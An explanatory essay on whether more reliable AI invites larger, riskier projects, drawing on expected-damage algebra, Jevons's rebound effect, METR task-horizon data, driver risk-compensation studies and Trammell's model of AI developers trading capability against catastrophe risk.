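# Whether more capable AI leads people to attempt larger and riskier projects

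## Expected damage as error rate times stakes

As AI becomes more capable, any particular project becomes less likely to fail, but people can also attempt projects that used to be too slow, expensive or difficult. Fewer failures reduce the total harm, while larger projects can increase it, so the outcome depends on how much larger the projects become. Economists study a similar pattern in energy use, where people may drive more when driving costs less. Road-safety researchers study whether drivers speed up when their cars protect them better.

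Suppose a company has 1 million dollars in a project with a 10 percent chance of going wrong, and would lose the whole sum if it did. The expected damage is 10 percent of 1 million, or 100,000 dollars. If AI does much of the work and the chance of error drops to 2 percent, the expected damage for a project of the same size drops to 20,000 dollars. But the company may decide that such a reliable tool justifies a bigger project. If the error rate stays at 2 percent, the expected damage is back at 100,000 dollars for a 5 million dollar project. For a 20 million dollar project it is 400,000 dollars, four times what it was for the original project without AI.

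The error rate fell by a factor of five, so the stakes can grow by a factor of five before they use up the gain. Write *p* for the error rate and *L* for the stakes, with 0 for the situation before the improvement and 1 for the situation after it. Expected damage rises when

*L*₁ / *L*₀ > *p*₀ / *p*₁

and the break-even growth in stakes equals the factor by which error fell. Because only the ratio counts, an improvement can look small and still make room for a great deal of growth. A further drop from 2 percent to 0.4 percent is a gain of 1.6 percentage points, against 8 points for the first drop, yet it allows another fivefold increase: a 25-million-dollar project at 0.4 percent again carries 100,000 dollars of expected damage.

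The error rate *p*₁ has to be the rate for projects of the new size. An AI that fails on 2 percent of million-dollar projects may well fail more often on twenty-million-dollar ones, which have more parts and fewer precedents. If it failed on 5 percent of those, the expected damage would be 1 million dollars, and the break-even growth would be only twofold.

### What the terms cover

The company in the example is the *principal*, the person or organisation whose plan the AI carries out. A *plan* is one undertaking that a principal decides on and that can succeed or fail. Its *error rate* is the probability that it goes wrong, either through bad execution or because the aim was mistaken. Its *stakes* are the loss if it goes wrong. This loss need not match the plan's budget. For example, a cheap change to the chemical dosing at a waterworks can do harm far beyond its cost. The loss can also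 fall on others instead of the principal. *Expected damage* is error rate times stakes, summed over all the plans that people attempt.

*Ambition expansion* means that people respond to cheaper or more reliable capability by attempting more plans, larger plans or less reversible ones. These increases multiply, so a company that runs three projects instead of one, each twice the old size, has six times as much at stake. This exceeds the break-even factor of five, and the expected damage comes to 120,000 dollars even though no single project looks reckless. The stakes can also rise on the same budget if plans become less reversible, for example if the company could once recover 800,000 of its million dollars after noticing an error and now can recover nothing.

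According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), people have calculated expected values since the 17th century, but the use of "risk" to mean probability times severity is fairly recent. This usage entered risk analysis through the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants, and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. The European Union's AI Act defines risk more loosely, as a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm, without specifying how to combine them (European Commission, *Article 3*).

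One reason to want that looseness is that the product treats a 10 percent chance of losing 1 million dollars as equal to a 2 percent chance of losing 5 million, and many sensible people would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that expected values rule out special caution about large disasters. If expected values decide, someone who counts every death equally must prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die to a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, because the expected deaths are half as many. Investment theorists often measure riskiness by the standard deviation of the outcome, which is about 300,000 dollars for the project that could lose 1 million and 700,000 for the one that could lose 5 million. For anyone averse to large losses, the break-even factor is therefore an upper limit, and a principal who could survive losing 1 million but not 5 million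 should stop well short of fivefold growth.

A thousand plans have the same total expected damage whether they fail one at a time or all at once, but recovery is much harder if they fail together. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a factory hall that has three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire can destroy them all. Similarly, a blind spot in one AI model could cause the plans of a thousand principals who rely on it to fail together.

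### Execution errors and mistaken aims

The error rate includes two kinds of error. In an execution error, the aim is sound but the work fails to achieve it. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, a flight-control program meant to stop the nose from rising too far pushed it down when it wasn't too high, because a failed sensor gave false readings. More than 300 people died. In the second kind of error, the aim itself is mistaken, so the result is bad even if the plan succeeds.

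Competence reduces execution errors. Suppose first that it has no effect on mistaken aims. Suppose also that the original 10 percent error rate consisted of 8.5 points of execution error and 1.5 points of mistaken aims, and that AI cuts the execution part to 0.5 points. The total is now 2 percent, as before, but mistaken aims make up three quarters of it. Even flawless execution would leave an error rate of 1.5 percent, so the break-even growth in stakes cannot exceed a factor of about 6.7.

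More competent people or systems could also do more damage when their aim is mistaken, because they may carry it out more fully. The management theorist Russell Ackoff wrote in The Systems Thinker's *Transforming the Systems Movement*, a 2004 conference paper: "The righter we do the wrong thing, the wronger we become." He built on Peter Drucker's distinction between doing things right and doing the right thing, and concluded that it is better to do the right thing badly than the wrong thing well. One of his examples was the American prison system, which he regarded as a school for crime. On that view, running the prisons better could lead to more crime.

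A comment on an AI alignment forum made the same point about human ineffectiveness in general. People bumble, the commenter argued, so many of their moves cancel out and the harm from a wrong goal stays limited. Someone ten times more intelligent would lose that buffer. The examples were rulers whose power let them act on their misunderstandings, among them Stalin with the collectivisation of farms and Tokugawa Iemitsu with the closing of Japan. (The other party to the exchange had suspected in advance that rulers offered as examples would turn out not to have meant well, which seems a fair worry about Stalin.)

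A little algebra helps to show how much the buffer matters. Let a share *m* of plans have a mistaken aim. Suppose that a botched good plan costs *L*, that a completed wrong plan does harm *H*, and that a botched wrong plan does no harm. If execution failures are equally likely for good and wrong plans, each percentage point off the execution error rate saves damage in proportion to (1 − *m*) × *L* and adds damage in proportion to *m* × *H*. Better execution, with the size of plans unchanged, therefore raises total damage only if

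*H* / *L* > (1 − *m*) / *m*

If one plan in twenty has a mistaken aim, the buffer argument holds only when completing a wrong plan does more than nineteen times as much harm as botching a good one. That seems likely for a plan to reorganise a whole country's agriculture but unlikely for an ordinary business project, so the argument is strongest for the largest plans.

One objection is that an AI capable of running a project may also be able to see that the project's goal is wrong and say so. In a related exchange, another researcher expected that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their own values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. The reply was that realising this is easy but actually helping is much harder. The commenter who had described the buffer granted that a smarter agent thinks further ahead than those rulers did,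 but doubted that foresight would grow enough to offset the added power.

The disagreement depends on whether advice about aims improves as fast as execution does. Advice may lag because botched execution often shows up quickly, as when software crashes or a delivery fails to arrive, and developers can train a system on such failures. A mistaken aim may take years to show, or may be visible only to people the principal never consulted. Better advice also helps only if the principal takes it.

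### Why the question arises for AI that tries to help

None of this requires an AI with goals of its own. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with its operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He used the more specific term "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. The definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability. An aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, fail to see that H would mind the side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano gives the example of an AI that goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges. He still counts this AI as aligned. In discussion with other researchers, he accepted that such mistakes could be catastrophic, and that it is technically possible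 for an AI to kill everyone by mistake while trying to do what people want.

Alignment in this sense determines neither the error rate nor the stakes. The error rate depends on what the AI knows and can do, and the stakes depend largely on what the principal asks for. An assistant that wants what its principal wants has no obvious reason to prefer small requests. Some researchers welcomed the definition partly because they expected incompetence to cause small problems and bad motives to cause large ones, which is plausible as long as the plans are small. Buying the wrong fruit means a second trip to the shop, but a similar misreading in a plan to rebuild a city's transport network could waste years. Christiano's account includes a partial safeguard. An aligned AI would decide whether to ask H a question by weighing how important the decision is to H, how confident it is in its own guess and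 how annoying the question would be. Larger plans should then prompt more questions, though he adds that the AI can also misjudge when to ask.

### Damage and net value

A rise in expected damage is not in itself a reason to reject a plan. The standard approach in decision theory is to maximise expected utility, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, good or bad, each weighted by its probability. Expected damage is only the bad part of that sum. Suppose the company's project earns 10 percent of its size when it succeeds and loses everything when it fails.

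| Error rate | Stakes (dollars) | Expected damage | Expected gain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 million | 100,000 | 90,000 | −10,000 |
| 2% | 1 million | 20,000 | 98,000 | 78,000 |
| 2% | 5 million | 100,000 | 490,000 | 390,000 |
| 2% | 20 million | 400,000 | 1,960,000 | 1,560,000 |

The project was not worth doing before the AI arrived, but with these returns it becomes worth doing once the error rate falls below about 9.1 percent. Below that threshold, every increase in size at the same error rate adds to the net value. A principal who calculates correctly and wants the highest expected return will pick the 20-million-dollar project, which quadruples the expected damage. Ambition expansion can therefore happen without carelessness or overconfidence, though either would add to it.

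Counting only damage also biases decisions towards doing nothing. In The Systems Thinker, Ackoff distinguished errors of commission (doing something one should not have done) from errors of omission (failing to do something one should have done), and thought errors of omission were more serious. His examples were IBM, which neglected small computers, and Kodak, which came late to digital photography. He observed that accounting systems record only errors of commission, so executives who want to keep their jobs do best by doing as little as possible. Expected damage has the same gap because it leaves out the harm from inaction, such as failing to develop a vaccine.

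Net value is also incomplete, because it ignores who receives the gains and who bears the losses. If the company collects the expected gain of 1.96 million dollars and a town downstream bears the expected loss of 400,000, the plan still has a net value of 1.56 million, but the town is worse off unless somebody compensates it.

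## When lower error leads to more damage: the rebound condition

Whether total damage rises depends on how strongly people respond to an improvement. Economists have studied this kind of response longest in fuel use. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that efficiency was the reason Britain burned so much coal. Many people in Britain at the time expected more efficient engines and furnaces to make the country's coal last longer, which Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas".

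Jevons pointed out that the coal an industry burns equals the number of plants times the average amount each burns. If blast furnaces come to need less coal per ton of iron, profits rise, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and customers buy more of it. Eventually, Jevons argued, the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. If that did not happen within one industry, he expected its growth to stimulate others that also burned coal.

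Jevons's most striking figures came from Scotland, where ironmakers cut the coal they needed per ton of iron to less than a third, while their total coal use rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. Efficiency can't have caused all of that growth, since Britain was also building railways and its population was rising. Jevons compared coal use before and after the improvement, but measuring its effect requires comparing actual use with what people would have burned without it.

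Jevons also wrote that Thomas Savery's early steam pump "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". The pump lost so much heat that it was too expensive to run. Similarly, an AI that nobody would trust to run a hospital's pharmacy causes no damage there until it becomes good enough to use. Jevons also expected a much cheaper engine to make "greatly extended works" possible, such as pumping sewage out of large towns and ploughing by steam, so his argument applies to larger undertakings as well as more of them.

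### How economists measure rebound

Suppose a more efficient car would save its owner 100 litres of petrol a year if she drove the same distance, but cheaper travel leads her to drive more, which uses 20 litres. The *direct rebound* is 20 percent, the share of the expected saving lost to extra driving. She may also spend the money she saved on a flight, which burns fuel too. If many drivers buy less petrol, its price falls and other people buy more. Economists add up these effects to get the *economy-wide rebound*. When it exceeds 100 percent, total energy use rises, which they call *backfire*.

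Direct rebound is the easier part to measure, because researchers can observe how much people drive or heat their homes. In *The Rebound Effect*, Sorrell (2007) reported on an assessment of more than 500 studies and reports for the UK Energy Research Centre, and put direct rebound for home heating, home cooling and car travel in rich countries at probably less than 30 percent, and perhaps nearer 10 percent for transport. He expected it to shrink over time, since people who are warm enough have little use for more heat. In poorer countries, where many people still want more heating or travel than they can afford, the few available studies found larger effects, some above 100 percent.

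The modern version of Jevons's claim, known as the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate, holds that if energy prices stay the same, cost-effective efficiency improvements inevitably raise energy use across the economy above what it would otherwise have been. Sorrell judged this unverified, because the theory rests on simplified models and the historical evidence is indirect and ambiguous. He found no sign that efficiency routinely backfires, but he thought the case for the postulate deserved more attention. He put economy-wide rebound at 10 percent or more and noted several studies in which it exceeded 50 percent, though he had little confidence in the exact figures.

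In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies and concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings.

| Method | Studies | Mean economy-wide rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated economies in which prices, wages and trade adjust | 21 | 58% |
| Other models of the whole economy | 4 | 62% |
| Statistical analysis of past data | 4 | 104% |
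| Growth accounting (energy used by the extra output that economists credit to technical progress) | 4 | 46% |

The individual estimates vary more than the averages suggest. An earlier study led by Brockway applied two methods to the same countries from 1980 to 2010. The statistical method gave a rebound of 13 percent for the United States and 208 percent for China, while growth accounting gave 40 percent and 77 percent. China's efficiency gains therefore raised its energy use according to the first method but lowered it according to the second. Another study in the review produced national figures from −2,716 percent for Brazil to 636 percent for Indonesia, a range that Brockway and colleagues called rather implausible.

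Some of the differences between the estimates are real. In the simulations, efficiency gains in industry produced an electricity rebound of 131 percent in Scotland but 27 percent in the United Kingdom as a whole, largely because Scotland exports a lot of electricity to England and Wales. Other differences come from assumptions. Most of the simulations treat the efficiency gain as free, which probably exaggerates the rebound. They also assume that the gain leaves the productivity of labour and capital unchanged, which probably understates it. Among the studies outside the main group of simulations, the reviewers gave particular weight to a global model that estimated rebound at about 50 percent by 2030. They also singled out an analysis of American data that found about 100 percent after four years. Sorrell worked on both reviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A large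 economy-wide rebound now seems more likely than a small one, but backfire has not been shown to be the general rule.

### The condition for damage

Jevons's multiplication works for damage too, as the number of plans times the error rate times the loss when a plan fails. The derivation from here is this reference's own. Suppose capability improves by 1 percent, and define five numbers:

- *a* is the percentage fall in the error rate for plans of a fixed size.
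- *n* is the percentage rise in the number of plans.
- *h* is the percentage rise in the size of plans.
- *b* is the percentage rise in the error rate when a plan becomes 1 percent larger.
- *m* is the percentage rise in the loss when a plan becomes 1 percent larger. (In the earlier calculation about mistaken aims, *m* was the share of plans with a mistaken aim.)

Better capability lowers damage by *a* percent. More plans raise it by *n* percent. Plans that are *h* percent larger fail more often, which adds *h* × *b* percent, and lose more when they fail, which adds *h* × *m* percent. For small changes these percentages simply add up, so damage rises when

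*n* + *h*(*b* + *m*) > *a*

The rebound is the left side divided by the right side. If the left side is 0.6 and *a* is 1, people's responses cancel 60 percent of the expected reduction in damage. If the rebound is above 100 percent, the improvement increases damage. If the five numbers stay constant, the condition also holds for large changes, and multiplying capability by *k* multiplies damage by *k* raised to the power *n* + *h*(*b* + *m*) − *a*. The earlier rule, that stakes must grow faster than error falls, is the special case in which the number of plans stays fixed, larger plans fail no more often than smaller ones, and losses grow in proportion to size.

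METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, makes a distinction that helps separate *n* from *h*. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Similarly, a company that builds ten unconnected websites has raised *n*, while one that builds a payment system ten times as large has raised *h*, and *b* and *m* apply only to the larger system.

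Suppose capability doubles, with *a* = 1, *n* = 0, *b* = 0.2 and *m* = 1.5. These values are illustrative, not measured. With *m* at 1.5, doubling the size of a plan multiplies the loss by about 2.8, as might happen if a larger failure also bankrupts suppliers. The two cases differ only in how much larger people make their plans.

| | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each plan | × 1.41 | × 1.62 |
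| Error rate | × 0.54 | × 0.55 |
| Loss if a plan fails | × 1.68 | × 2.07 |
| Expected damage | × 0.90 | × 1.14 |
| Rebound | 85% | 119% |

Damage falls by about 10 percent in one case and rises by about 14 percent in the other, yet the error rate falls by almost the same amount in both. Someone who tracked only failure rates would see nearly identical progress. The break-even point is a 50 percent increase in plan size for each doubling of capability. (For a change as large as a doubling, the share of the expected saving that people lose comes to 80 and 128 percent instead of 85 and 119, but the two measures cross 100 percent at the same point.)

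The other numbers matter as much as *h*. With *h* = 0.5, an 11 percent rise in the number of plans cancels the remaining benefit. With *h* = 0.7, damage falls by about 10 percent instead of rising if losses are proportional to size (*m* = 1). The formula takes *h* as given, so it cannot explain why people choose larger plans when their tools improve.

The value of *a* is also unlikely to stay constant, because competence removes execution errors more readily than mistaken aims. If the earlier 10 percent error rate consists of 8.5 points of execution error and 1.5 points of mistaken aims, and doubling capability halves only the execution error, the total drops to 5.75 percent. Plans 38 percent larger would cancel that gain. Once execution error is down to 0.5 points, another doubling lowers the total only from 2 to 1.75 percent, and plans 8 percent larger would cancel the gain. The same growth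 in plan size after each doubling could therefore reduce damage while AI is unreliable and increase it once AI is reliable.

### How fast error rises with size

Nobody has measured *b* for real plans, but tests of AI on tasks of different lengths give a rough idea of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR runs an AI on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the AI's chance of success at each length. The "50 percent time horizon" is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

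In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours or more. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports second-hand that the model's 80 percent horizon is just over three hours. From 3 to 16 hours, task length grows by a factor of 5.3 and the failure rate by a factor of 2.5, from 20 to 50 percent. If task length is a proxy for size, *b* is about 0.55. Using that value instead of 0.2 changes the result in the milder of the two worked cases from a reduction in damage to an increase of about 2 percent.

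That result depends on the least certain part of the measurement. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take eight hours or longer. If the model's true 50 percent horizon were 32 hours, *b* would be about 0.39 and damage in the milder case would fall by about 4 percent. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

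The tasks also differ from real plans in that METR describes them as self-contained, with success criteria a computer can check. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, so if large plans tend to be messier than small ones, error rises faster with size in practice than on the chart. Failures also cluster in certain tasks. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its 50 percent horizon, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A principal who learned to recognise the tasks that the AI always fails could avoid much of the damage without making any plan smaller.

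OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Doubling the length raised the failure rate from 54 to 65 percent, which implies a *b* of about 0.27. This is lower than the figure from METR's tests partly because a failure rate already above half has less room to rise. The kind of work made a bigger difference than the length. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

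In the same data, the failure rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77 to 54 percent between March and October. That is a large gain for seven months, but if people had used it to take on work with only 43 percent more at stake, expected damage would have returned to its March level.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of research tasks AI can finish in practice. If he is right, today's error rates on real work are higher than we would expect from the chart. But *b* depends on how quickly failures increase as tasks get longer, so higher error rates alone don't determine it.

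METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. This suggests that *a* is smaller where success is hard to check. It is usually hard to check whether a plan's aim was well chosen, so the gains in coding may be weak evidence about the risk of a mistaken aim.

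### Where coal and damage differ

A factory that burns more coal is certain to pay a larger bill, so its owner stops expanding when another ton costs more than it earns. Expected damage may never appear in a principal's accounts. A plan with a 10 percent chance of failure and one with a 2 percent chance look the same there if both succeed, and if one fails, the loss may fall on outsiders. A principal can therefore expand well past the point where the added damage outweighs the added gain.

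One cause of rebound is also weaker when the principal doesn't pay for the AI's errors. People drive more in an efficient car because each kilometre costs them less. A lower error rate saves the principal money only on errors it would have paid for. If a company never expected to pay for polluting a river, it has no reason to build a bigger plant just because its AI makes a spill less likely. But the AI may also cut the cost of designing and running the plant, which gives the company a reason to expand regardless of the effect on the river.

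Sorrell's account of where backfire is likely makes this second route important. He thought backfire more plausible for general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines and electric motors, than for thermal insulation, which does one job. He thought it especially plausible when producers adopt the technology early in its development, and when it saves labour and capital as well as energy. AI that does a wide range of work for businesses looks more like the steam engine. Demand for heat also levels off once a house is warm, but it is less clear where demand for larger plans would level off, though money, customers and the principal's attention all limit it.

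Backfire also takes less growth in size for damage than for energy use. A bigger furnace does not usually burn more coal per ton of iron. For coal, then, *b* is about 0 and *m* is about 1, and growth in size has to match the efficiency gain before total use rises. With *b* = 0.2 and *m* = 1.5, the same growth in size counts 1.7 times as much. If the 58 percent average from the simulated economies described growth in the size of plans, the rebound in damage would be about 99 percent. The 71 percent average from the other 12 studies would give about 121 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because no evidence shows that plans grow as readily as energy use does. But a rebound well short of backfire for coal could be enough to cancel a safety gain.

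### Jevons's argument for knowledge work

Aaron Levie, co-founder of the business-software company Box, has applied the argument to office work. He predicts that most future use of AI will go to work that people don't do at all today, including software projects, contract reviews and medical research that nobody would otherwise have done (quoted in Willison, 2025). Levie sells software to companies, so he has a commercial interest in predicting that cheaper work will lead to much more of it.

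The software engineer Addy Osmani (2025), in *The Efficiency Paradox*, agrees with Levie and explains the mechanism. Many useful projects are not built because they cost too much. A company may never build an internal tool that would take an engineer two weeks, but it will if the job takes three hours. Osmani also describes a three-person startup that could once maintain one product and now maintains four. If each product has as much at stake as the original, the error rate has to fall by a factor of four to keep total expected damage constant.

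Osmani thinks the pattern is so consistent that those who expect efficiency to reduce demand should bear the burden of proof. The energy research doesn't support that much confidence, since Sorrell found no routine backfire even for coal's successors, and Osmani offers examples instead of measurements. His prediction and Levie's are also about the amount of work, so they make a rise in *n* plausible, but many of the new projects may be small. An internal dashboard that fails may waste only the three hours it took to build.

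Some of the extra work could prevent damage. A company that has AI review contracts it used to sign unread may catch a clause that would have ruined a much larger deal. In the formula, that review counts as one more plan, with a small expected damage of its own, but it also lowers the error rate of the deal it checks. How much a rise in *n* adds to total damage therefore depends on how much of the new work is starting new ventures and how much is checking existing ones.

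## Why safer tools invite more risk

The rebound condition depends on how much people enlarge their plans when AI improves, but it doesn't explain why they might. They might do so because larger plans become cheaper. Even if AI saved no money, people might take more chances because they feel better protected. Safety researchers use the term *risk compensation* for taking more risk because an improvement has made each risky act less dangerous. Most of the evidence comes from drivers.

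The idea goes back at least to the late 1930s. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter of *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, begins with an argument from that time that better brakes do not in themselves make driving safer. According to this argument, drivers soon learn how quickly the car can stop and then leave the same relative margin as before.

### Peltzman and Wilde

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that without such devices 20 percent more people would die on the roads each year. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that these studies ignored the safety equipment buyers would have wanted without any law, and the tendency of drivers to take more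 risks when they are better protected. He concluded that these two effects cancelled nearly all of the expected gain. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians did, and there were more non-fatal accidents.

Peltzman's tentative explanation was that drivers drove more "intensely" because a crash had become less likely to kill them. The economist David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, gives an example in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. When his seven-year-old daughter wanted to undo her seat belt to fetch a book from the back of the car, he slowed from 65–70 miles an hour to 55 until she had it. Henderson adds that faster driving has the benefit of saving time, but Peltzman was asking only whether the rules had met their goal of reducing deaths and injuries, so his result doesn't measure net value.

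In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory, *risk homeostasis*, in which people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches a target level. If he was right, a safer car cannot reduce accidents for long once drivers notice that it is safer. A lasting reduction would require a change in their target. Peltzman's drivers trade safety against speed, so they might give up some or all of a safety gain. A lasting fall in deaths after an improvement that everybody knew about would therefore count against Wilde's theory but not against Peltzman's.

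People almost certainly respond to safer tools by taking somewhat more risk. Economists use the example of a steering wheel with a spike pointing at the driver's chest, and it is hard to believe that people would drive as fast behind one. But a spike is a much bigger change than a padded dashboard, and we need data to know how much drivers respond to ordinary safety improvements.

### The evidence from ordinary traffic

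Researchers who re-examined Peltzman's question soon found less offsetting than he had. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting over time, but the protection from the devices appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Another critic objected that Peltzman had not separated cars from motorcycles, whose riders get no protection from a padded dashboard. When the two were separated, the rules appeared to have reduced deaths, and pedestrian deaths had not changed.

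Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reported that most earlier tests had found that riskier driving offset some of the benefit of safety measures. But those tests relied on totals for whole countries or regions, which makes it hard to see what any one driver did. The 2006 study found that riskier driving appeared to offset the protection from early airbags and antilock brakes.

Data on individual crashes have a different problem, which is that police accident reports cover only people who crashed. The chance of dying on a trip is the chance of crashing times the chance of dying in the crash. Suppose seat belts halve the chance that a crash is fatal, but belted drivers crash 20 percent more often. Someone who studies only crashes will conclude that belts cut deaths by 50 percent, when the true figure is 40 percent. The reports include the extra crashes, but they don't show how many crashes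 there would have been without belts.

In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that this flaw undermines most research on car safety. In laboratory crash tests and studies of police reports, seat belts appear to cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent. In studies of overall death rates, some of which compared American states that introduced belt laws in different years, the reduction is about 10 percent. Compensation doesn't explain the whole gap, because careful drivers are more likely to buckle up, and studies of police reports therefore attribute part of the effect of careful driving to the belt. The studies also measure somewhat different things, as Maheshri and Winston acknowledge.

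Between 2000 and 2023, seat belt use in the United States rose from about 70 to 92 percent, while road deaths fell by about 2 percent. If belts cut each wearer's risk by 45 percent, the figure from one series of crash tests, and nothing else changed, deaths should have fallen by about 14 percent. Maheshri and Winston struggle to name other changes that could have hidden so large an effect, but by 2023 Americans were driving more miles and had smartphones. The comparison is at best weak evidence that drivers responded to belts by taking more risks. Maheshri and Winston also worked together on the airbag study, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

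### The evidence from racing

There is less of this noise in motor racing, where the same drivers compete on the same tracks, mostly in dry weather, and the organisers decide what safety equipment they use. Sobel and Nesbit studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing organisation, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007). They compared 21 years of accident reports with the dates of new safety requirements, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007).

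Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) quotes Sobel's finding that a 10 percent improvement in the safety of the cars led to about 2 percent more reckless driving. If the 10 percent is a fall in the chance that a crash injures the driver, and the 2 percent is a rise in the number of crashes, then injuries fall by 8.2 percent instead of 10, a rebound of 18 percent. Sobel expected more accidents and fewer injuries, which he called a win-win situation because fans enjoy crashes.

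As a check, Sobel and Nesbit followed five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, and found that they had more accidents as their cars became safer. This makes it less likely that the overall result came from changes in who was racing, although the five were also getting older. Andrew Maness later analysed 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and estimated that drivers' response to a 10 percent improvement in safety was up to 3.8 percent, which by the same arithmetic is a rebound of up to 34 percent.

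Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied the abrupt introduction of a device that restrains the driver's head and neck in a crash. According to NASCAR's *A legacy of safety*, the device became mandatory in 2001, the year the champion Dale Earnhardt died in a race. Sobel and Nesbit's data did not cover it, as Ross (2009) points out in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*. Pope and Tollison found that the device almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while the number of accidents per race rose. It also put spectators and pit crews at greater risk, because they were exposed to the extra accidents but not protected by the restraint.

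The effect of that device is hard to isolate, because NASCAR was also changing its tracks and cars during the same period. But the drivers clearly kept most of the safety benefit, since nobody died in NASCAR's top three series in the 20 years after Earnhardt's death. NASCAR is therefore good evidence that risk compensation happens, but not that it is large, at least for the people the equipment protects.

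*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* suggests a higher rebound in Formula One, about 100 percent, with safety changes from 1963 to 1973 leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. None of these numbers transfers directly to a company planning a project with AI. Racing drivers win by taking risks that most people have no reason to take, which may be why they respond so visibly to safety changes.

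### Trammell's model

The economist Philip Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), worked out when a rational person should be expected to give back some, all or more than all of a safety gain. His running example is an AI developer whose system either causes a catastrophe or works safely. The developer chooses *C*, which stands for how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. Other people have already done an amount *S* of safety work. The chance of survival is

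exp(−*C*/*S*)

which equals 1 when *C* is zero and falls towards zero as *C* grows. More safety work makes it fall more slowly. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and survival is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value the developer places on life without the system. The expected payoff is therefore

(*C* + *k*) × exp(−*C*/*S*)

In the terms used earlier, *C* is the size of the plan, and the error rate rises with size.

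Raising *C* slightly increases the payoff on survival at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer should keep raising *C* until the two rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. The chance of survival is then exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)). If *S* is smaller than *k*, even the first step isn't worth taking, and *C* stays at zero.

Let *k* be 1. When *S* is 1, the developer deploys nothing and survival is certain. When *S* is 2, the best choice of *C* is 1 and the chance of survival drops to 0.61. When *S* is 10, the best choice is 9 and the chance drops to 0.41. If the developer had kept *C* at 1 while *S* rose from 2 to 10, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 39 percent to about 10 percent. Instead it rises to 59 percent, a rebound of about 167 percent. The developer hasn't made a mistake and is much better off by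 its own measure, because its expected payoff has risen from 1.2 to 4.1.

Doubling safety work (*S*) lets the developer double capability (*C*) at the same chance of survival. If *k* is zero, the developer does so, and the chance stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does, as in Wilde's theory. If *k* is positive, the developer more than doubles *C*, so the chance of survival falls. For example, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 triples the best *C*, from 1 to 3. A developer with little to gain from deployment mostly wants to protect the life it already has, but as the possible gains grow, that life becomes a smaller share of what it could lose. More safety work raises the chance of survival only if *k* is negative, meaning that the developer regards life without AI as worse than the catastrophe.

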